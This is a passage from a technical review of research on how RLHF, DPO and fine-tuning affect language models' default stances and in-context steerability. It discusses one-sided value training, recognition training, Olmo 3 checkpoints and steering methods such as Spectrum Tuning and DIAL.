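Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with finished chat models and found that post-training lowered in-context steerability on many tasks, but they couldn't tell from this comparison which part of post-training was responsible. One possible cause is training that always favours one side of a question on which people reasonably disagree. A developer might do this deliberately, or only because slightly more of its raters preferred that side.

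### How training amplifies a small preference

For a prompt $x$, RLHF and DPO both look for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as the most popular way to stop a model from drifting too far. As before, a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, although many papers use $\beta$ for the penalty's strength instead.

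If training could set every probability freely, the best solution would be the formula given earlier, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. If there are only two answers and the first earns $\Delta$ more reward, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers and a reward gap of 0.1, the favoured answer's share rises from 50% to 73% at $\beta = 10$, and to over 99% at $\beta = 50$.

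Under the Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to turn people's comparisons into reward scores, a gap of 0.1 means that people choose the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time, which is a very weak preference. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model would reproduce that split, and at higher values it would exaggerate the majority. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms between which a person has no strong preference, where the trained model would choose one nearly every time.

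Rewarding two answers equally doesn't make the rarer one more common either. If the starting model gives one correct answer 95% of the time and an equally good one 5% of the time, the formula leaves those odds unchanged. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the ideal solution tends to be concentrated, so better optimisation wouldn't prevent the narrowing.

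Dropping the KL penalty would make matters worse, at least in theory. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the optimal solution would then put all its probability on the single best-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes replacing the penalty with a term that rewards varied output, so that the optimal solution matches people's preferences.

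### Why a narrow default need not reduce steerability

The formula treats each prompt separately. Adding "my family's needs come first" to "Should I take the job abroad?" creates a different prompt, with its own starting probabilities and rewards. A model could give the majority's answer to the original question almost every time and still answer the longer version exactly as the user wants. If the training data includes prompts with such personal details, and the reward favours answers that fit them, the same amplification makes the model more responsive to what users say about themselves.

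Training can make the model less likely to follow the added sentence if the reward doesn't take that sentence into account. Suppose the starting model follows it 99% of the time, but the reward model still scores the career-first answer 0.1 higher. At $\beta = 10$, the trained model would follow the sentence 97% of the time, and the user would hardly notice the change. At $\beta = 50$, it would follow the sentence only 40% of the time.

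If training never includes such prompts, the formula doesn't determine how the model will respond to them. That depends on how the model generalises from its training prompts, which only an experiment can show.

### Training models toward one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues ran that experiment. They call it default collapse when a model's responses to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective and rarely express alternatives. Steerability loss means that instructions to take another perspective become less effective, so the user needs stronger or less natural prompts, or can't get that perspective at all.

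Their questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, and the two actions represent opposite ends, or poles, of a dimension. In one question, a traveller can fix the itinerary in advance or decide along the way, which reflects their comfort with uncertainty. Other dimensions contrast individual choice with loyalty to a group, or deference to authority with equal standing. Neither action is wrong, so a good model should be able to recommend either.

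The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each pole of each dimension, for 12 runs per setup. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. Each run made three passes through only about 220 to 250 training questions, with each question shown in both answer orders. The researchers kept a third of the questions in five topic areas, and every question about work or family, for testing.

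To test steering, they described a pole as a principle and told the model that it "MUST follow the decision principle without exception". A question counts as steerable only if the model gives the requested answer for both poles. A model that always recommends a fixed itinerary therefore scores zero, even though it appears to follow every instruction to plan ahead.

Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of the test questions. After supervised fine-tuning, it was steerable on 0.9% and chose the trained side by default on every question. The table shows how this happened. Its last two rows come from a second test without answer options, in which the model replied in its own words and a judge model rated its position. A score of 4 is neutral. In the default row, 7 means fully on the trained side. In the last row, the model was asked to take the opposite side, and 7 means fully on that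 side.

| Llama-3.1, supervised fine-tuning | Before training | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable multiple-choice questions (%) | 88 | 27 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Default position in own words | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Position when told to take the opposite side | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

Each update uses one question, so 48 training examples were enough to cut steerability from 88% to 27%. The loss was just as large on topics Llama had never trained on. At the end of training, steerability was 1% on questions about work and on questions about family. Llama had evidently learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 also became harder to steer toward the opposite pole during training.

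The damage looks less severe in the models' written answers. After 1,314 updates, Llama picked the trained option almost every time, whatever the instruction, but its written answers still leaned toward the opposite side when instructed to. By the end, they had lost about half of their initial lean toward the requested side. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers stayed steerable through most of training and declined only at the last two checkpoints. Most people ask for text rather than a choice between A and B, so the 0.9% figure overstates what a typical user would lose.

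### Weaker penalties and divided raters

The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini show most clearly that a model's default can collapse while the model stays largely steerable. The default collapsed almost completely at every setting of $\beta$, but steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta = 0.5$ and fell below 25% at $\beta = 20$. A developer could therefore give a model a firm default and preserve most of its steerability by keeping it closer to the starting model.

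Under RLHF, the default moved gradually, as the formula predicts. Llama chose the trained side on 52% of questions at $\beta = 5$, 69% at $\beta = 20$ and 92% at $\beta = 1{,}000$. At the weakest settings, the model kept choosing the side it already favoured, because a small change in the odds can't reverse a strong initial preference. These values of $\beta$ don't transfer to other experiments, since the effect depends on $\beta$ multiplied by the reward gap. The gaps here were small, with medians between 0.08 and 0.50 when all the training labels agreed.

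Multiple-choice steerability fell at every $\beta$, and faster at higher values. But when the models wrote their own answers, steerability fell with the length of training rather than with $\beta$. After 48 updates, all the runs scored between 5.96 and 6.17 out of 7 for taking the requested side. By the end of training, they had dropped to between 4.30 and 5.50. The run at $\beta = 10$ finished at 4.31 and the run at $\beta = 1{,}000$ at 5.38, which a weak penalty can't explain.

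Some of the steerability lost in RLHF may reflect a general decline in the model. The training compared only the two answers with each other, so nothing kept their combined probability high. At $\beta = 10$, the two answer letters ended up with 13% of the model's probability, and the judge model rejected almost a third of the written answers as malformed. This objection is weaker for the supervised results, because in six of the 12 runs the letters kept at least 80% of the probability and steerability was still no higher than 0.9%.

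The researchers also made the preference data less one-sided by flipping some of the labels. With 25% of labels flipped, the default at the highest $\beta$ collapsed as completely as with unanimous labels (93% against 92%). The reward model had favoured the majority's side on at least 83% of new questions in every dimension. With 45% flipped, the default collapsed less completely (70%), and the reward model was close to chance, favouring the majority's side on about two thirds of new questions.

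A minority of one in four therefore had almost no effect on the model's default behaviour. However, the researchers flipped one randomly chosen label per question, so the reward model could not distinguish a real minority from careless labelling. If the minority's views had followed a pattern, such as preferring flexible plans only for holidays, the reward model could have learned it.

### Whether the models can't or won't follow the instruction

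A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits, or because it can but gives the other answer anyway. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues gave each model the description of a pole and asked which of the two answers matched it, specifying that they were not asking for the model's own preference. They call it a "won't" failure if a model passes this recognition test for both poles but doesn't follow the instruction, and a "can't" failure if it fails both tests.

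Most failures were of the "can't" kind. Recognition fell along with steerability. For Llama under supervised fine-tuning, recognition dropped from 76% to 11%. The researchers then further trained the fine-tuned Llama models on only recognition questions about both poles. The table shows the result, along with a replication on survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans.

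| Share of test questions (%) | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values: trained side by default | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Cultural values: steerable | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Cultural values: recognised | 76 | 11 | 94 |
| Political survey: trained side by default | 50 | 93 | 90 |
| Political survey: steerable | 46 | 31 | 66 |
| Political survey: recognised | 13 | 33 | 64 |

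Recognition training restored steerability without undoing the default in most runs. It did so on the unseen topics too (94% for work and 93% for family). The model's written answers also followed instructions better than before any training, scoring 6.63 out of 7 compared with 6.28, although 13% were now invalid. In one of the 12 runs, the default weakened a lot, and the model chose the trained side on only 35% of questions. The loss of steerability was generally reversible, which suggests that one-sided training had left the relevant knowledge in place.

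"Can't" is a misleading name for this failure because the recognition test has the same two options as the steering test. A model that has learned to pick the trained side whenever it sees those options will fail both tests, even if it understands the principle. Llama's written answers support this interpretation, since it could still argue for the opposite side at a stage when it failed nearly every multiple-choice steering question.

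The survey results also conflict with the idea that steering depends on recognition. During one-sided training on political questions, recognition rose from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Even before training, the model could be steered on many questions it failed to recognise. Dierking and colleagues say their experiment doesn't establish that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability.

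They also note that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike. Both give a principle and two answers, and the correct response is the answer that fits the principle. Recognition training therefore rewards the model for using the principle in the prompt, whichever side it favours, which one-sided training never does. On this reading, the recovery is an example of gains carrying over, because practice with one kind of instruction restored the ability to follow a closely related one.

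### Whether the same thing happens to deployed models

Dierking and colleagues write that their setup is "not meant to characterize deployed LLMs", whose training combines many objectives and values. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model on about 2.27 million instruction-tuning examples covering mathematics, code, science, conversation and safety. Around 359,000 of them, or 16%, teach precise instruction-following, and the developers kept only responses that met the stated constraints. A model that ignored its prompts would do badly on those examples, but it would do very well in the one-sided experiments.

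Mixing objectives can also prevent the damage that training on one of them causes. When Ettinger and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on IFEval-style constraints, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores, much as Pyatkin and colleagues had found. When they trained on a mix of mathematics, code, constraints and general chat, the model reached a similar IFEval score and kept its chat quality, which they credit to the judge model that scored its chat responses. They didn't measure steerability, but if it behaves like chat quality, a product's training mix should protect it to some extent.

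A large and varied dataset can still be one-sided in one respect. The developers of Olmo 3 built preference data for its reasoning models by pairing a response from Qwen3-32B with a worse one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, for each of 200,000 prompts. They wanted the pairs to differ in quality of reasoning. But if the larger model also tends to be more formal, for example, the preferred response will usually be the more formal one, whatever the subject. Training on such pairs could make informal answers harder to get, even though nobody decided that formal answers were better.

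Evidence on the diversity of Olmo 3's outputs supports the view that the training data matters as much as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed three Olmo 3 lines through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The line that learned from two teacher models lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning. With broader data, the steepest fall came during DPO. On some tasks, nearly all the lost diversity came from the model making fewer errors, which does not harm users. On others, the correct answers became more alike.

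That study also found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty modestly reversed the narrowing caused by DPO. This seems to contradict the theory, in which removing the penalty leads to a single answer. The reason may be that the penalty ties a model to its starting point, which is already narrow after DPO. Real training runs also stop long before they reach the theoretical optimum, so the theory is a poor guide to how much diversity a particular product will lose.

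All of this concerns default behaviour, and the DPO results on GPT-4.1 mini show that default behaviour can narrow while steerability survives. An experiment that Dierking and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring steerability, because it tested how far models relied on information in the prompt that contradicted facts they had memorised. This reliance first rose during instruction tuning and then fell. If the same pattern holds for preferences and styles, some instruction tuning would make a model easier to steer and further tuning would make it harder, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints could miss both effects.

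### Olmo 3 at each stage of training

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) measured steerability at each stage of Olmo 3's post-training, using a form of activation steering. The method trains a small add-on to shift a model's internal processing toward or away from honesty, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call the model honest or dishonest. Clark tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty often conflicts with another value, such as loyalty.

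The steering score rises when the add-on changes answers in the intended direction. It falls when answers change the wrong way, or when the add-on alters replies to unrelated questions, such as what the model's favourite colour is. The table shows Clark's scores for the 7-billion-parameter models alongside the instruction-following scores that Ettinger and colleagues report.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | IFEval | IFBench | Steering score |
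|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 81.7 | 27.4 | 1.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 82.0 | 29.3 | 0.6 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 32.3 | 0.3 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 77.9 | 30.0 | 4.2 |
| Think, after DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 1.2 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 88.2 | 41.6 | 6.4 |

In the Instruct line, which is for ordinary conversation, instruction-following improved at every stage while steerability fell. In the Think line, which reasons before answering, both dipped after DPO and then rose. DPO lowered steerability in both lines, which is consistent with the GPT-4.1 mini result. The base model scored zero, perhaps because it hadn't learned to follow instructions, so the first round of training may have helped.

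These differences are too small to support a strong conclusion. The best of the six scores is 6.4, while the same method reached 43.9 on Gemma-3-12B. Clark reports a typical standard deviation between runs of about 5 to 7, as large as the whole range in the table. The intended changes affected only 2.5% of honesty questions for the final Instruct model and 14.5% for the final Think model. The study also covers only one value for these checkpoints. In addition, a model that resists changes to its activations may still respond well to a written request.

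Clark suggests that safety training gives the Instruct models filters that block unwanted personas, while reasoning training keeps the Think models' internal structure more flexible. But the Think line's supervised fine-tuning also included about 90,000 safety examples, drawn from the same three collections that Clark names for the Instruct line. The lines also differ in their teacher models, response lengths and mix of reinforcement learning tasks, any of which could have produced the difference.

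## Training models to be steerable

None of the training described so far was meant to make models easier to steer. Researchers have also tried to train for steerability directly, and the results help explain the gap. If this training removes most of the errors, developers could have made the models steerable all along but trained them for something else. If steerability improves while instruction-following doesn't change, progress on one doesn't depend on progress on the other.

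### Rewarding a model for small steering errors

Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, w(z_0)\, \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

which is the squared distance between the user's target $z^*$ and the rewritten text $\hat z$. The weight $w(z_0)$ is larger for unusual source texts, so that common kinds of text don't dominate the training. The goal-space had only two axes, reading difficulty and formality, and each of the 3,072 training requests changed just one of them.

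For each request, the model wrote 64 versions of the text, and a program measured how far each one was from the target. The training algorithm kept the eight closest versions and the eight furthest. It then made the close ones more likely relative to the far ones, by an amount that depended on the difference in their distances from the target.

The table gives average results on 1,024 requests about 64 new texts. In the last two rows, the reward counted only one part of the error.

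| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

On average, a single attempt by the trained model came closer to the target than the best of 128 attempts by the original model. The trained model also needed only the prompt, not the exact target. At least for these two attributes, much of the original model's error therefore came from how developers had trained it.

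Nearly all the improvement was in miscalibration. Orthogonality, the measure of side effects, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's text gives the final figure as 0.121, but in its table that number belongs to the best of 128 attempts.)

The original model's starting average of 0.147 understates its side effects, because the 13.2% of texts that it copied unchanged count as having none. Without those copies, its average would be about 0.169, a little above the trained model's. The trained model never copied a text, and it made much larger changes with about the same side effects.

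In the run whose reward was based on miscalibration alone, the model was scored only on how closely it made the requested change, much like an instruction-following check that gives partial credit. Steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.210, about half the reduction that the full reward achieved, but orthogonality more than doubled. In this small setting, then, training on the stated request improved steerability but also led to more unrequested changes.

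The run that rewarded only low miscalibration did worse even on miscalibration than the run with the full reward. Chang and colleagues suspect overfitting. If the reward doesn't depend on formality when the request is about reading difficulty, very different rewrites earn the same reward, and the model gets little guidance in choosing between them. The run that rewarded only low orthogonality left the texts further from the requested amount of change than returning them unedited would have.

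Chang and colleagues also tested the fully trained model on requests to change both attributes, which it had not seen in training. Before training, orthogonality (a measure of side effects, where lower is better) averaged 0.216 when the two changes went in the same direction and 0.330 when they went in opposite directions. After training, the averages were 0.322 and 0.317. The researchers describe this as better control over each attribute separately. The gap did almost vanish, but about nine tenths of the narrowing came from side effects getting worse on the ordinary, same-direction requests. Side effects on the unusual, opposite-direction requests barely improved.

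This is probably because the original model tended to make texts harder and more formal together, which helped with ordinary requests for both changes. Training on one attribute at a time weakened that tendency. Users who wanted both changes may still have ended up closer to their targets overall, because the trained model was much better at getting the amount of change right, and orthogonality measures only the direction.

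### When the reward is also the test

IF-RLVR raised scores on checkable constraints but made the answers worse. Training on steering error could also raise scores while making answers worse, because the reward and the test use the same two formulas, and a model can score well by learning what they measure.

In the trained model's chatty version of the newspaper article about a singer, the formality score fell by 17.3 points, as the user wanted. The formula counts adverbs and interjections as informal, and the model raised adverbs from 4.3% of the words to 14.2% and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%. Many readers would find the result overdone. When asked to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read, the model cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, as a human editor might. Without human ratings, we can't tell which kind of rewrite is more typical.

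The two-attribute test also can't detect changes in length, vocabulary or content. The reward didn't measure any of these, and the miscalibration run shows what can happen to an attribute the reward leaves out. Chang and colleagues expect that training on more attributes could bring new difficulties, and they tried the method on only one small model.

Vafa and colleagues trained a method for steering image models. Its scoring has a similar problem, although real people did the steering. The user types one prompt and gets an image. In each later round, the system shows two variations, and the user picks one or keeps the current image.

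The training leaves the image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged. It adjusts only the settings $\phi$ that control how different the suggested variations are, in order to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\, r(h_\phi) \,\right]$$

where $h_\phi$ is the image the user ends up with and $r$ is its similarity to her goal. The settings depend on the round and on whether she accepted the last suggestion, since large changes are more useful early on and small ones near the end. A simulated user, which always picked the image closest to the goal, stood in for people during training. To judge closeness it used DreamSim, a program designed to imitate human judgements of similarity.

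Vafa and colleagues then recruited 500 people to steer toward goal images, with five attempts each. One set of goals came from ordinary image captions and the other from descriptions of geometric tile patterns, which are harder to put into words. The table shows how often the last image was closer to the goal than the first.

| Way of steering | Ordinary images | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the text prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
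| Choosing between random variations | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Choosing between trained variations | 74.2% | 70.7% |

The average improvement also more than doubled from the first row to the last in both sets. It's less clear how much the training added beyond letting people choose. The 12-point difference on ordinary images has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference on tile patterns is only 4 points. DreamSim also scored the final images, so the trained system may have an advantage that human raters wouldn't confirm. The gain over rewriting prompts is more certain, because part of it came from choosing between random variations, which involves no training.

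These users got closer to their goals even though the model was no better at following instructions. The main drawback was the computing power required, because the method changes the image model's internal inputs and running it for the participants took a server with eight high-end graphics processors.

### Controlling how often each view appears

Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching to prevent the default collapse that they observed after one-sided training. A developer chooses a target $q$, such as an even split between two views, and the training solves

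$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p^\pi \,\|\, q) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the usual RLHF objective, $p^\pi$ is how often the model expresses each view, and $\varepsilon$ is how far that may differ from the target. They prove that the best solution changes only the frequency of each view $s$. Among responses that express the same view, the relative probabilities stay as ordinary RLHF would have left them. The frequencies become a compromise between the RLHF result and the target:

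$$p^*(s) \;\propto\; p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\, q(s)^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ runs from 0 to 1 and grows as the constraint gets stricter. Suppose ordinary RLHF would make a model recommend a fixed itinerary 99% of the time, and the target is an even split. When $a$ is 0.5, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the model recommends a fixed itinerary 91% of the time. When $a$ is 1, it does so half the time.

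The tested version is an approximation. At each step, the model writes eight answers to each of eight questions, and a judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rates the position of the relevant answers from 1 to 7. An answer earns extra reward if recent answers have expressed its position less often than the target requires. At the same time, a separate reward model pushes the model toward one side of a different cultural value.

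The method was tested in two runs on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In the first, the target covered questions about deference to authority, and the model's divergence from it fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the target covered individual choice against loyalty to a group, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. On the values where the reward model scored one side higher, the Llama model's preference for that side still rose, from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. The method therefore protected a value only if the developer had set a target for it.

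Some of this progress would matter little to a user. In the second run, the gain came mainly from neutral answers falling from 24% to 14%, because the target left no room for them, but a user may want a balanced answer. The method also pools answers across questions, so a model could match the target by always siding with the group on one question and always with the individual on another. As in the image study, the same judge supplied both the reward and the final scores.

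Even a perfect match to the target would concern only default behaviour. Dierking and colleagues leave to future work whether the method preserves steerability, perhaps when combined with recognition training. In their other experiments, recognition training restored steerability and mostly kept the default behaviour.

### Learning to adapt from examples

Spectrum Tuning, the method that Sorensen and colleagues developed alongside their test suite, faces a harder test because the final tasks come from data sources that the training never used. It trains a base model on sequences in the suite's format, such as one person's survey answers in random order, and minimises the loss that the suite measures, added up over all the answers:

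$$L = -\sum_k \log P(y_k \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k)$$

Here, $z$ is the description, $x_k$ is a question and $y_k$ is the person's answer. Only the answers count toward the loss. In a fifth of the sequences, the algorithm leaves out the description and skips the loss on the first answer, since the model would have little basis for predicting it. The model trains once on each of about 38,800 sequences.

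The model learns from the first answer to cover the whole range of possibilities. One training task, for example, is a request for a random country in Asia, followed by a shuffled list of countries. Any country could come first, so the best prediction gives them all the same probability, whereas a chat model often names the same country every time. The model learns from later answers to adjust to what the earlier ones reveal about the person or process that produced them. It also matters that training makes only one pass through the data, because repeated passes could make the model overconfident in answers it had already seen.

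On the new multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 15 comparisons with base models and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in three, got worse in two and didn't change significantly in ten. On free-text tasks, 28 of 33 comparisons were ties. Base models are hard to beat here because their original training already rewards predicting text with well-judged probabilities. Spectrum Tuning mainly teaches them that the order of the examples doesn't matter, that the examples all come from the same source, and that only certain answers are valid. Since accuracy hardly changed, the lower loss probably reflects better-calibrated confidence more than a better understanding of each person.

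The method also made answers more varied. Given only a description, Spectrum-tuned models averaged 36.7 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 11.7 for the developers' chat models and 5.8 for base models.

The table compares the base, Spectrum-tuned and chat versions of each model, in that order. The survey columns cover predictions of individuals' answers to the World Values Survey.

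| Model | Survey accuracy (%) | Survey loss | IFEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1 / 42.6 / 40.4 | 1.50 / 1.36 / 4.10 | 43.6 / 40.7 / 80.6 | 6.9 / 5.9 / 53.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1 / 44.3 / 40.6 | 1.74 / 1.48 / 4.35 | 72.6 / 71.2 / 87.1 | 33.5 / 30.4 / 63.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 / 41.7 / 39.4 | 1.57 / 1.42 / 1.76 | 29.6 / 37.7 / 79.3 | 3.6 / 3.6 / 24.6 |

Spectrum Tuning lowered survey loss in all three model families, while IFEval scores stayed near the base model's in two and rose by eight points in Llama. In-context steerability can therefore improve with little or no gain in instruction-following. The chat models showed the opposite pattern, gaining on IFEval while their survey predictions got worse.

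Compared with the chat versions, Spectrum-tuned models were two to four points more accurate on the survey but 16 to 42 points worse on IFEval, and their chat quality was far lower, which is a serious drawback for most uses. In a separate test on open-ended prompts, they often missed simple requirements such as answering in five words. They are also trained to match whatever the description and examples call for, including harmful content, so a developer would have to add safeguards. The training takes little compute by current standards, at 16 to 30 hours on four graphics processors.

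Sorensen and colleagues suggest that good chat and good steerability may be fundamentally in tension, but one of their experiments gives some reason for optimism. When they applied Spectrum Tuning to the finished chat models instead of the base models, the chat models' multiple-choice loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08, on a scale where the standard Spectrum-tuned models have a loss of 1. Post-training had therefore not destroyed the ability to make well-judged predictions from examples. The comparison doesn't include IFEval, so it doesn't show whether these models also kept their ability to follow instructions.

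### Setting how strongly an instruction applies

A user who asks for a short answer may get one that is too short, and asking for it to be "slightly" short doesn't reliably help. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small add-on that lets her set the strength of an instruction with a number, $\alpha$. It learns to imitate a combination of the model's predictions with and without the instruction:

$$\pi_\alpha \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; \pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

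At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary prompting. Suppose the model is choosing between ending its answer and continuing it, and the instruction "keep it short" raises the chance of ending from 10% to 50%. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the chance is 25%, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is 90%.

Dong and colleagues strengthened prompts in much the same way, but had to run the model twice for every token. The add-on needs only one run because it changes the model's activations at a single layer. In the main speed test, it kept 96% to 99% of the usual output speed on Gemma-2-9B. Each training example pairs an instruction with a request and a randomly chosen strength between 0.5 and 2. The add-on learns from the model's own predictions, so it can't simply learn to score well with a judge or checker.

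On 100 concepts held out from training, increasing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 raised the concept's presence in Gemma's answers from 0.20 to 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers also wrote the strength into the prompt, as a number or as a phrase from "very slightly" to "extremely". Going from the weakest wording to the strongest changed the score by only 0.10 to 0.21, a weakness that a yes-or-no test of instruction-following would miss.

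A second version of the add-on, trained on a wider mix of instructions, improved IFEval scores when the researchers combined it with an ordinary prompt. At $\alpha = 1$, scores rose by 2 to 12 points in five of six models and fell by less than half a point in the sixth, Qwen2.5-7B. At $\alpha = 2$, three of the six models scored lower than with ordinary prompting alone. Qwen got better at including particular words at that setting, but worse at requirements that apply to the whole response, such as its length. Dong and colleagues similarly found that moderate steering helps with both constraints and personas, while stronger steering helps only with personas.

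These gains are on familiar kinds of constraint, since the training data covered all 25 of IFEval's instruction types. It also included 376 of IFEval's 541 base requests, though not the same instruction texts. The researchers report similar gains on the prompts whose requests were not in the training data, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation, but those prompts still use the same types of instruction.

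The setting also controls only the strength of an instruction, so a user who wants 120 words has to try several values to find the one that comes closest. Fluency also falls from 1.63 to 1.26 out of 2 as $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 2 in the concept test.

Side effects may grow too, because the formula strengthens every difference the instruction makes, including unwanted ones. If asking for a harder text also makes it more formal, a higher setting should make it even more formal. The scores in *DIAL* for concepts, fluency and relevance to the request wouldn't show this, but testing the add-on on Chang and colleagues' four attributes would.
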